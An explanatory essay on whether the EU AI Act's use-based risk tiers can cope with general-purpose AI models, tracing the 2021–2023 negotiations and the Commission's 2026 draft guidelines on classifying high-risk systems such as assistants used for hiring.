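# Can laws that classify AI by use keep up with general-purpose models?

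## Sorting AI by use, and why changing capabilities strain it

Use-based classification sets the legal duties for an artificial intelligence (AI) system according to what people use it for, not its design or capabilities. Such a law attaches heavy duties to software that ranks job applicants and none to a spam filter. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Legislators in Canada, Colorado and South Korea have written their own versions.

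Classifying AI by use is basically sensible. An applicant whom a program wrongly rejects loses the same job whether the program is a simple scoring formula or a neural network, so a rule about hiring tools can outlive any one technique. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, strain this approach. One such model can rank applicants, filter spam and do thousands of other tasks, and its successor a few months later may do them much better or take on new ones. The list of risky uses has to stay accurate as these capabilities change.

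### The four tiers of the EU AI Act

In *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council of the EU presents the law as a pyramid with four levels of risk. Each level covers specific uses of AI, and the rules are stricter toward the top.

Banned practices are at the top. The European Commission counts nine, including one added by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026. One ban covers emotion recognition at work, so an employer may not run webcam software that guesses from employees' faces which of them are bored.

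The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems, which a firm may put on the EU market only if they meet strict requirements. The maker of CV-sorting software, for example, must assess and reduce risks, train the software on good data, keep logs, document how it works and make human oversight possible. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use appears in Annex III. That annex groups risky uses into eight areas, such as education, and lists specific use cases under each, such as scoring exams.

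The next tier carries only transparency duties. For example, the maker of a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. All other systems fall in the bottom tier, which carries no special duties. The Commission puts the vast majority of systems now in use in this tier, including spam filters and AI in video games.

Sorting by risk is older than AI. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers worried about over-regulation wanted inspectors to spend their limited time on the worst dangers and leave everyone else alone. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, Fry also points out that calling something a risk implies that somebody can estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and that nobody can do this for some AI technologies. The estimate is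 even harder to make when the people drafting a list of risky uses must judge a use years before they know what the models used for it will be able to do.

### Who is who, and what a general-purpose model is

Suppose an AI company trains a large language model, a software firm builds a recruitment tool on top of it, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to shortlist cashiers. Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The AI company is the model's provider, and the software firm is the recruitment tool's provider. The supermarket is a deployer because it uses the tool in its own work.

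The language model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build it into many products. A general-purpose AI system is a product, such as a chat assistant, that is based on such a model and can itself serve many purposes. The recruitment tool does only one job, so it is not a general-purpose system even though it runs on a general-purpose model.

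A system's tier depends mostly on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The tier therefore depends heavily on what the provider writes, though how far a provider can avoid a tier through its wording is a contested legal question.

General-purpose models have their own rules, outside the pyramid. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable, says the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Lawmakers added the rules for models late in the negotiations. Only part of the EU's law therefore depends on classifying AI by use.

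*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why older AI products suited laws that classify AI by use. The developer of a task-specific system starts with a task, collects examples with known right answers, and trains the system to reproduce those answers. Testing is fairly simple, because the developer can hold back some of the examples and count the system's errors on them. Developer and customer both know what the product is for. The typical products, used for hiring, lending or screening tenants, raise much the same concerns about fairness and accountability, so one set of duties suits them all.

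The developer of a general-purpose language model, by contrast, trains it to predict missing words in enormous amounts of text, and the model gains other abilities as a result. Customers then adapt it by giving it instructions in plain language or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The original developer may not know about any of this. Different customers may use the same model to screen tenants, write children's stories and draft contracts. A tenant may face discrimination, while a lawyer's client is more at risk from an invented citation or a leaked secret. No single test covers all these risks, and scores on general benchmarks only weakly predict how well the model will do a particular job.

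Wang and colleagues still conclude that the law should regulate uses rather than models. A model's many uses have so little in common that a rule aimed at the model can only target technical properties, such as its size or the computation used to train it, and these are poor proxies for harm. They would accept rules based on technical properties only as a last resort, where rules about use are impractical, the danger is severe and plausibly comes from the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule exceed the harm it does. Their defence of use-based classification deserves weight because they also think general-purpose models break many of its working assumptions.

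### The pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling (2018) review his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge also proposed responses to this problem, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. Most aim to make mistakes less harmful and easier to correct. They include keeping several technical options open, avoiding dependence on a few very large installations, watching for errors and preferring reversible decisions.

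A related claim is the pacing problem, which the American law professor Gary Marchant defines in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology outpacing "the speed of governance and regulation". A much-cited example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, in which the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Legislators thought carcinogens were rare, but scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. The courts would not let regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the clause until 1996.

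The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, according to the Council of the EU, and now expects the rules for Annex III uses to apply from 2 December 2027. That is more than six and a half years after the proposal, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the second of those years.

However, most new technology doesn't require the law to change, as Bennett Moses (2003) points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. Killing someone with a newly invented device is murder, and the driver of the latest car must follow the existing rules of the road. When a new technology fits existing law awkwardly, courts can often resolve the problem. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex was formed. The law had different rules for the telephone and the post, and telex was instant like a call but written like a letter. The court applied the telephone rule,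 which settled the matter without a statute. Leenes, a Dutch scholar of technology regulation, describes a similar case in which the Dutch Supreme Court held that electricity counted as an asset under an old provision because people can control it, transfer it and put a value on it.

Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that delay is wise. The paper describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson argues that the resulting statutes freeze early designs and favour large firms that can afford to comply. A recent example in the paper is Bluesky, a small platform that withdrew from Mississippi after the state required social-media platforms to verify users' ages. Dickinson thinks general law on fraud, contract and injury, which judges extend case by case, would work better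 in nearly all instances.

Dickinson and Marchant both think that agencies have become so weighed down by procedure that they avoid updating their rules. Dickinson infers that legislatures should give them fewer rules to update. This is persuasive as a general caution, but less so for the harms at the centre of the AI Act. Case-by-case law develops only when people sue, and the Commission's stated reason for acting is that people often cannot find out why an AI system decided as it did. A rejected applicant may therefore never know there is anything to sue over. Bennett Moses, who is sympathetic to judge-made law, also concedes that it is slow and piecemeal.

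### Technology-neutral drafting

A legislature that expects technology to change can try to write technology-neutral rules, which are framed in terms of effects or functions. Classifying AI by use is one way to do this. For example, a rule on "software for ranking job applicants" covers software built with techniques that nobody has invented yet.

The European Union's law on genetically modified crops shows what can happen otherwise. According to Wang and colleagues, the law targets crops altered with recombinant DNA, a specific laboratory method. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can also produce commercially useful plants. The resulting crops largely escaped the rules, although their risks may be at least as great.

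Technology-neutral wording has drawbacks, however. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes a trade-off in which abstract rules last longer but leave people less sure of what the law requires today. The right balance depends on factors such as how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need certainty. Bennett Moses borrows an example from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. A restaurant owner who wants to spare customers annoyance can put up a sign reading "no dogs allowed", which wrongly excludes well-behaved dogs and wrongly admits screaming children. A sign banning anything that annoys patrons would be more accurate but much harder to enforce. Small firms have the most trouble with this kind of uncertainty. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), a company can easily follow an order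 to install a certain component, but an order to achieve a certain result may leave it unsure which equipment will do. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that advocates of technology neutrality use the term in several different senses, and doubted that neutrality always achieves what legislators want from it.

A deeper objection is that a rule can look neutral and still depend on the technology its drafters knew. English law once held that a landowner owned the air above a field all the way up to the heavens. This didn't seem to be a rule about technology, but it made sense only while no one could fly, and in 1815 a court worried that a balloonist would be trespassing on every farm he passed over. Governments license radio frequencies on the assumption that signals on the same frequency interfere, which better equipment may make untrue. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological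 “Disruption” of the Law's Imagined Scene*, calls the typical setting and actors that lawmakers have in mind the "imagined regulatory scene." When people use technology in ways that change this scene, the rule can stop serving its goal even though every word of it still applies.

A list of high-risk uses rests on the assumption that a firm builds a product for one known job, tests it for that job and states the job in the manual. Annex III applies regardless of the algorithm, but it suits some kinds of product much better than others. A chat assistant fails to fit the assumption in almost every respect, whereas a CV sorter built on the same model still fits it fairly well. The objection to use-based classification therefore applies to some products and hardly at all to others.

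### Adaptive regulation and the tools for updating a category

If nobody can write a list that lasts, lawmakers can still plan to revise it. Adaptive regulation is designed from the start to be reviewed and changed as evidence comes in. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American environmental, health and safety rules in 2010 and found few programmes that met their standard for "planned adaptation", which requires a programme both to revise its rules when new knowledge appears and to take steps to produce that knowledge. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener later distinguished discretionary adaptation, where an official decides whether to change the rule, from automatic adaptation, where the rule specifies in advance what will change and when.

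Regular review makes the law less certain, and California's experience with electric cars gives some idea of how much. In 1990 the state required carmakers to begin selling zero-emission vehicles from the 1998 model year, and it scheduled a review every two years. The reviews let regulators respond when the cars proved harder to build than they had hoped, but they also led to repeated delays and revisions. Carmakers could not rely on the target, and each review gave them a new reason to lobby against it. Koops suggests a compromise in which the statute stays abstract, lower-level rules supply the concrete detail, and both are evaluated periodically.

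Lawmakers and regulators have roughly seven tools for keeping a category current:

- Legislative amendment: the legislature rewrites the law itself, which can change anything but requires a new political majority.
- Delegated act: the European Commission changes parts of a law that the legislators have opened to it, unless Parliament or the Council objects.
- Guidance: a regulator publishes its reading of a category, which clarifies the borders but cannot add a new entry.
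- Scheduled review: the law obliges an authority to re-examine the category at set times, usually without obliging it to change anything.
- Expiry date: the rule lapses on a fixed day unless lawmakers renew it.
- Numerical threshold: the law draws a line at some measurable quantity, so that new products fall on one side or the other without a fresh decision.
- Advance approval of changes: a product's maker describes its planned changes at the first assessment and may then carry them out without a new one.

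The AI Act already includes a version of the last of these. Under Article 3, a later change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or intended purpose can count as a "substantial modification" unless the provider planned for it in the original assessment.

The tools differ in what happens when lawmakers and regulators are too busy or too divided to act. An outdated entry stays in force if removing it depends on an amendment, a delegated act or the outcome of a review. A rule with an expiry date lapses, even if it was working. A threshold keeps sorting new products, which is useful as long as the number is still appropriate.

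### Four ways a category can go wrong

The right tool depends on what has gone wrong. Bennett Moses lists four general problems: there may be no adequate law for new conduct, the legal status of that conduct may be unclear, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may no longer serve a purpose. These problems take four more specific forms in laws that sort AI by risk.

A harmful new use may be missing from the law's list. For example, the AI Act of 2024 banned eight practices, but not apps that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Lawmakers had to add a ninth ban in 2026 because guidance could not have added one.

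In other cases the list is adequate, but the same product is put to both listed and unlisted uses. A teacher asks a chat assistant to plan a lesson, which is not a listed use, and ten minutes later asks it to grade the class's final exam, which the Act treats as high-risk. The software is the same for both requests. Adding entries to Annex III would not help, because the difficulty is in matching a product to an entry.

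A listed use may also become more or less dangerous as models improve. Bennett Moses imagines a genetically engineered breed of dog that always behaves perfectly, which would make the restaurant's sign too strict. Exam grading could likewise become less dangerous if software made fewer mistakes than tired examiners do. But it could just as easily become more dangerous if schools trusted the software so much that they dropped the human second marker and nobody caught the remaining mistakes. An authority would therefore need evidence from schools, not just evidence that models had improved, before it moved the entry.

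Finally, a numerical threshold may stop tracking what lawmakers chose it to track. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Wang and colleagues object to such thresholds because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computation. Such a threshold can miss a misinformation bot that took little computation to train and catch a harmless climate model. US air pollution law has had a similar problem. In 1990 Congress graded smoggy regions by how far they exceeded the ozone limit, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour, and set duties for each grade. The same law told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it, so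 the grades no longer made sense, and extensive lawsuits and rewriting followed.

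## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024: adding rules for models like ChatGPT

The European Commission's original AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, but the version that lawmakers agreed on in December 2023 had a chapter of them. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 explains only part of this change, because national governments had by then been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year and had already reversed their position once.

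The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree to an EU law of this kind. Each settles on its own version of the Commission's proposal, and negotiators then work out a common text. Member states take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the chair, known as the Presidency, drafts the compromises.

### From no duties to high-risk duties

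The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* called the proposal "future-proof" in its basic choices and promised flexible mechanisms for adapting it to new concerns. The law would intervene only in concrete situations that gave good reason for concern, or soon might. Recruitment and exam grading are concrete situations, but answering whatever a customer types is not.

Under the 2021 proposal, a company selling a general-purpose chat assistant would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements if it advertised the assistant for ranking job applicants. If it advertised the same product as a general assistant, its main duty would have been the chatbot disclosure in Article 52, which KEI's *New EU AI legislation* reproduces.

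Slovenia, which held the Presidency in late 2021, proposed to exempt such products. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose in the legal sense. Because the Act's requirements depended on intended purpose, selling such a system would not trigger any of them. The chat company would have had no duties under the Act merely for putting its assistant on the market.

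France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and took the opposite approach. By 17 May, national officials were discussing a French text with a new definition of general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech Presidency then produced the final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022).

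The Czech text applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk task. Where the requirements mentioned a system's intended purpose, providers were to read "possible use" instead. A chat assistant can rank job applicants, so its maker would have had to check its own product against the requirements, keep the technical documents available to regulators for ten years and help other firms that built high-risk products on it. Before the requirements applied, the Commission would have adapted them to general-purpose systems, with member states keeping the final say. The deadline for this was 18 months after the law's entry into force, which would have been early 2026.

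A company could escape these duties by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, but it had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion failed if the company had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. It is hard to see how the maker of a popular chat assistant could have met that condition, since teachers will use the assistant to grade essays whatever the instructions say.

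BusinessEurope, the employers' lobby, complained that regulating general-purpose systems so broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The complaint has some merit. If a possible high-risk use is enough to classify a model as high-risk, nearly every competent chat model qualifies, and the tier no longer separates dangerous products from ordinary ones. A mediocre model barely able to rank applicants would be in the same tier as the best model in the world.

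### ChatGPT and Parliament's rules for foundation models

National diplomats unanimously approved the Czech text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council of the EU announced on 6 December that it had adopted its position, but ChatGPT had not influenced its rules for general-purpose AI, because the text had been approved before the release.

Parliament's committees had planned to vote on the Act in the first quarter of 2023 but did not do so until May. Meanwhile, academics debated whether the law's method still worked. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that the risk-based approach was too limited for generative systems, because providers do not build them for one setting and enormous numbers of people use them in settings the providers never considered. They suggested treating general-purpose AI as a risk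 category of its own.

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, argued instead that the heavy duties should fall on specific high-risk applications. The three thought a developer could not sensibly manage the risks of every possible use of its model, which was roughly what the Council wanted developers to do. They would still have set some minimum standards for all large generative models and required firms along the supply chain to help one another comply.

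Parliament went further towards regulating the model itself than Hacker and colleagues wanted. It adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. The position added rules for "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, following Parliament's text, defines these as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

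Under this version the chat company would have had duties before anyone used its model for anything. It would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with help from independent experts;
- check its training data for bias and unsuitable sources;
- test the model throughout its life for safety, predictability and security;
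- limit its energy use, once technical standards for this existed;
- write instructions that let other firms meet their own duties, and register the model in an EU database.

Excluding high-risk uses in the instructions would not have exempted the company from these duties. Because the model generates text, the company would also have had to disclose that the output was AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data.

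These last duties are the clearest sign that ChatGPT influenced the drafting. Parliament's summary gives it as the example, and the Council's rules for general-purpose systems, finished before its release, included nothing on copyrighted training data or illegal output. The evidence is circumstantial, but the dates fit. General-purpose AI was already on the agenda, but ChatGPT probably pushed Parliament towards regulating the model directly and addressing the particular problems of systems that generate text and images.

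Parliament still supported classifying AI by use. In the same vote, it lengthened the list of high-risk uses, adding systems meant to sway voters and the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms. The weakness of its rules for foundation models was that they had no lower tier. A small firm giving away a modest foundation model under an open-source licence would have faced the same basic requirements as OpenAI.

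### The three-country paper and the December deal

On 18 November 2023, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed on a joint paper opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models. According to Table.Media, a German news service that had obtained the paper, the three countries opposed any statutory regulation of these models. All three had backed the Council's text in the diplomats' unanimous vote a year earlier, and France had drafted requirements for general-purpose systems during its Council presidency.

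France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The chat company would have followed a code of conduct, with no penalties at first (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). It would also have produced a model card, a short document explaining how the model works (ITPro, *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*).

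Critics blamed pressure from Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were both building foundation models. They may well be right, but the governments also cited the principle that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". This was a fair description of the Commission's 2021 proposal.

Ten days later Spain, which then held the Council Presidency, circulated a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Spanish officials noted that the Council and Parliament had regulated different parts of the supply chain for much the same reason, and they merged the two approaches. Providers of all general-purpose models would have basic duties, mostly about documentation, copyright and marking AI-generated content, and providers of models with "systemic risk" would have more. The compromise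 kept codes of practice as a partial concession to the three governments, but a company that didn't follow the code would have had to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The draft presumed that a model belonged in the upper tier if its training had used more than 10^26 operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It also kept a version of the Council's old rule. A company whose chat assistant could do even one high-risk task would have had to list such uses in its instructions and meet adapted high-risk requirements. The company would therefore have had one set of duties for its model and another for the product built on it.

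Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. They dropped the separate high-risk duties for assistants that were merely capable of a high-risk task, and lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations. Under the final law, the chat company must document its model, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If its model is in the upper tier, the company must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The company has the full high-risk duties only if it offers the assistant for a high-risk use. Another firm that turns the assistant into a hiring tool takes on those duties.

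Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late, but those rules took effect before the duties for the list of uses they started with, now in Annex III. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the chapter on models applies from August 2025, 28 months before the Annex III duties are due. One reason is that the model rules do not have to wait for technical standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for models and was pointing companies to a code of practice instead.

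### Should rules attach to uses or to models?

The final text did not end the argument of 2023. Wang and colleagues, who would regulate models only as a last resort, argue that model-level rules are broad in scope but shallow in substance because they ignore how people use each product. They make a similar criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could enable critical harm, and which the governor vetoed in 2024. They also point out that the law has generally not held makers of general tools liable for what people do with them. For example, telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

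The opposing view is that some dangers come from the model itself, whatever its maker says it is for. The Spanish draft defined systemic risk in roughly this way, as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, and warned that nobody may understand a model's outputs when it is released. Wang and colleagues concede that rules about technology make sense when the aim is to make something impossible and not just illegal. Their example is nuclear safety, where the law strictly limits access to the material before any accident happens.

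Suppose a chat model can find a flaw in a hospital's booking software and write the code to exploit it. Its maker describes it as a general assistant, and Annex III does not list hacking hospitals. Adding an entry would achieve very little, because the person using the system would be the attacker, who would ignore requirements such as appointing a human overseer. A rule aimed at the model's maker applies to someone who can act on it, by testing for the skill before release, training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious accounts and stopping thieves from copying the model.

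Wang and colleagues examine a similar problem, the use of AI to make biological weapons, by tracing the steps from a bad intention to actual harm and asking what makes each step difficult. A would-be bioterrorist with excellent advice still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, which governments can control. The same method gives a more worrying result for the cyberattack on the hospital. The attacker already has easy access to a computer and an internet connection, and mostly lacks skill and time, which a capable model supplies. The case for a model-level rule looks stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although a pandemic would be far worse.

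The hospital example also supports part of their objection. The hospital's own security staff would ask the model much the same questions as the attacker, hoping to find the flaw first, so a rule that made developers remove the skill altogether would take it from them too. The attacker might switch to a smaller model that falls below the law's threshold. Testing the model also can't show whether the hospital has installed last month's updates or kept a backup. Security duties for hospitals would help against every attacker, including those who don't use AI.

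On balance, the example supports a narrow duty on the makers of the most capable models to test for such skills, limit obvious abuse and keep the model secure. It gives no reason to abandon the use tiers. With a hiring tool, by contrast, the employer knows what the tool is for and can check its results against real applicants, while the model's maker may not know that the tool exists. Duties work best when they fall on whoever can foresee a danger and act on it, and for some dangers that is the model's maker.

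The EU's chapter on models is also less shallow than the general criticism suggests, because the extra duties require companies to find and reduce risks. Computing power is used only to decide which companies owe those duties. Relying on a poor proxy is still a problem at that step, since a company whose model falls just under the threshold escapes the duties unless the Commission designates the model.

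### Two classifications side by side

The negotiations left the use tiers largely intact. The 2024 law has the same eight areas as the Commission's 2021 list, though individual entries changed. The Council's 2022 text removed three, including the detection of deepfakes by police, and added two, including life and health insurance, but those changes predate ChatGPT. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that most of the Act's provisions still apply to systems, not models.

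The use-based tiers could not accommodate general-purpose models, as the Council's attempts make fairly clear. The Slovenian text treated these models as having no use, which excluded all of them, while the Czech text treated them as having every possible use, which included nearly all of them. Neither approach separated powerful models from weak ones, so lawmakers had to add a second classification based on capability.

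EU lawmakers were also lucky with the timing. The flexible mechanisms the Commission had promised in 2021 let it amend annexes, such as the list of high-risk uses, but only Parliament and the Council could add a chapter with its own categories or give a new AI Office power over models. They took about two years, counting from Slovenia's draft, and could do it that quickly because the law was still under negotiation. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2024, lawmakers would have had to reopen a finished law.

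## General-purpose assistants and agents: whose intended purpose counts?

Under the 2023 deal, the maker of a chat assistant has the full high-risk duties only if it offers the assistant for a high-risk use. In practice, makers often describe the use vaguely. For example, a company might sell an assistant for almost any office work, and a supermarket might use it to pick the best five of forty applicants for a cashier's job. Annex III lists ranking job applicants as a high-risk use. Whether the assistant is now a high-risk system, and who has to meet the requirements, depends on whose purpose counts under the law, the maker's or the supermarket's.

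The European Commission gave its first detailed answer on 19 May 2026, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines had been due on 2 February. The Commission delayed them to take account of earlier comments, according to a law firm's commentary, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). It then accepted comments on the draft until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In September the Commission's online checklist for companies, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still pointed to the draft, so the wording may change.

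The guidelines will not bind anyone even when final, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But national market surveillance authorities, which check whether companies have classified their systems correctly, will probably start from the Commission's reading.

### The test in Article 6

Article 6(1) sets the test for AI in regulated products. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. Whether AI counts as a safety component depends partly on what a fault could do. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), another law firm's guide to the draft, gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it may still be a safety component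 because a fault could cause a carbon monoxide leak or an explosion.

Under Article 6(2), a system's class depends on its intended purpose for nearly all the uses listed in Annex III. Article 3(12) defines this purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's own material. Article 3(13) separately covers foreseeable misuse, which by definition is outside the intended purpose. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

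According to the European Commission's draft, the supermarket's system would still be high-risk even if a person decides whom to hire. The ranking has the same purpose when a recruiter reads it, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding oversight cannot exempt one.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence the decision. Article 6(3) gives four ways to qualify, and a provider needs only one:

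- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register or booking interviews.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a written assessment.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as signs of bias in last year's hiring, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
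- It does preparatory work, such as indexing documents or converting CVs to a common format.

The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. Software may sort documents into folders, but it loses the exception if it labels some of them "useful" and others "less useful", because that is a judgement about the case. A program that writes job descriptions can qualify if a recruiter has already decided which skills the job needs, but it is high-risk if it sets the qualifications applicants must have.

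A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exception. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height alone isn't necessarily profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement. A program that checks past hiring for inconsistencies would normally qualify for an exception, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Ranking applicants involves judging how well each would do the job, so it will nearly always count as profiling. The Commission also considers that rankings influence hiring too much to qualify for an exception, even if they didn't count as profiling.

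Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must record their reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can overrule them and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules. The Commission can amend the four conditions by delegated act, so this part of the test can change without a new law.

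For products with one job, the test works fairly well. The European Commission's draft goes through more than twenty recruitment tools, and most of the classifications are easy to predict. One of the newer tools scores applicants' spoken answers and could question them through an animated avatar, and the phrase "evaluate candidates" in Annex III covers it without amendment. The test also separates products that are technically very similar. A program that ranks candidates for an employer is high-risk, while a program that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker is not, because the job-seeker controls it and the employer never sees the result.

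### Products sold for any purpose

A general assistant can do both of those jobs and hundreds more. The European Commission deals with such products mainly in paragraph 12 of the draft, which covers everything from the manual and sales material to the contract and terms of service. If these present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

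A sentence in the terms of service also does not protect a provider whose advertising suggests the opposite. Suppose the terms forbid customers to use the assistant for hiring, but the company's website shows a personnel manager using it to choose between CVs. The exclusion fails because the overall presentation promotes that use. A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk tier has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

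Paragraph 12 also brings capability into a test that is supposed to depend on use. An assistant that could not keep forty applications apart in 2023 may have a successor that ranks them easily. The product may then move into the high-risk tier because the use has become feasible, even if the company's brochure hasn't changed. This helps the law keep up with improving models without being amended, but a provider could find its product in a different tier after an ordinary model update.

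Paragraph 12 brings back, by interpretation, a milder form of part of the Council's abandoned Czech text of 2022. Under that text, an exclusion would not have counted if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The Commission's draft has no such condition, so a consistent exclusion seems to work even if the provider suspects that some customers will ignore it.

A court might not accept paragraph 12 as it stands. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider has specified, and a company that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it. The Act also defines foreseeable misuse separately, which suggests that a use does not become an intended purpose just because it is foreseeable. But a company that advertises an assistant "for every task in your business" has arguably specified hiring, and ignoring such claims would reward providers for being vague. The Commission's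 reading seems fairly strong for products marketed to employers, and weaker for a consumer app advertised only for recipes and holiday planning.

Taken literally, paragraph 12 would make many popular assistants high-risk for every use in Annex III, from grading exams to assessing asylum claims. A provider would have to show that one product meets the requirements for all of these uses, and most will probably prefer to exclude those uses. They would then have to stop advertising their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, which many providers do now, according to DLA Piper.

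### The provider's purpose or the user's?

Law firms have read the draft somewhat differently. DLA Piper starts from the position that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user chooses what to do with it. On this view, the supermarket may have the provider's duties, rather than the assistant's maker. But the firm then acknowledges that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption against providers who market their products broadly. Freshfields starts from the definition in Article 3(12) and treats the provider's description as decisive. However, it writes that high-risk uses "may potentially" be part of a broadly marketed system's purpose, a hedge that is not in the Commission's draft.

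DLA Piper's starting point is hard to reconcile with the definition, which names the provider. It better describes Article 25, which sets out how others can take over the provider's duties. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes them over by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one that stays high-risk, or by changing the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

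The choice of reading matters a lot to the supermarket. The maker can test once whether the assistant marks down women or older applicants, and every customer benefits. A supermarket cannot inspect the model, and if testing fell to employers, two hundred of them would have to repeat the same tests. However, the maker doesn't know what the cashier's job involves or who usually applies for it, the kind of difficulty Hacker and colleagues raised in 2023. The Act's usual division of labour, in which the provider tests the product and the deployer supervises its use, suits hiring quite well, but it requires a provider that has accepted the role.

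### One assistant and forty job applications

How the duties fall depends on what the maker has written and what the supermarket does.

**The marketing does not mention hiring.** The maker sells "an assistant for all your work" and mentions no limits. Under paragraph 12 the assistant is high-risk, and the maker is its provider. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the maker must meet the technical requirements, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, affix the CE marking and register the system. It must also run a quality management system and keep its documents for ten years. These duties apply from December 2027. The supermarket is a deployer, so it must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls and tell applicants that it is using such a system.

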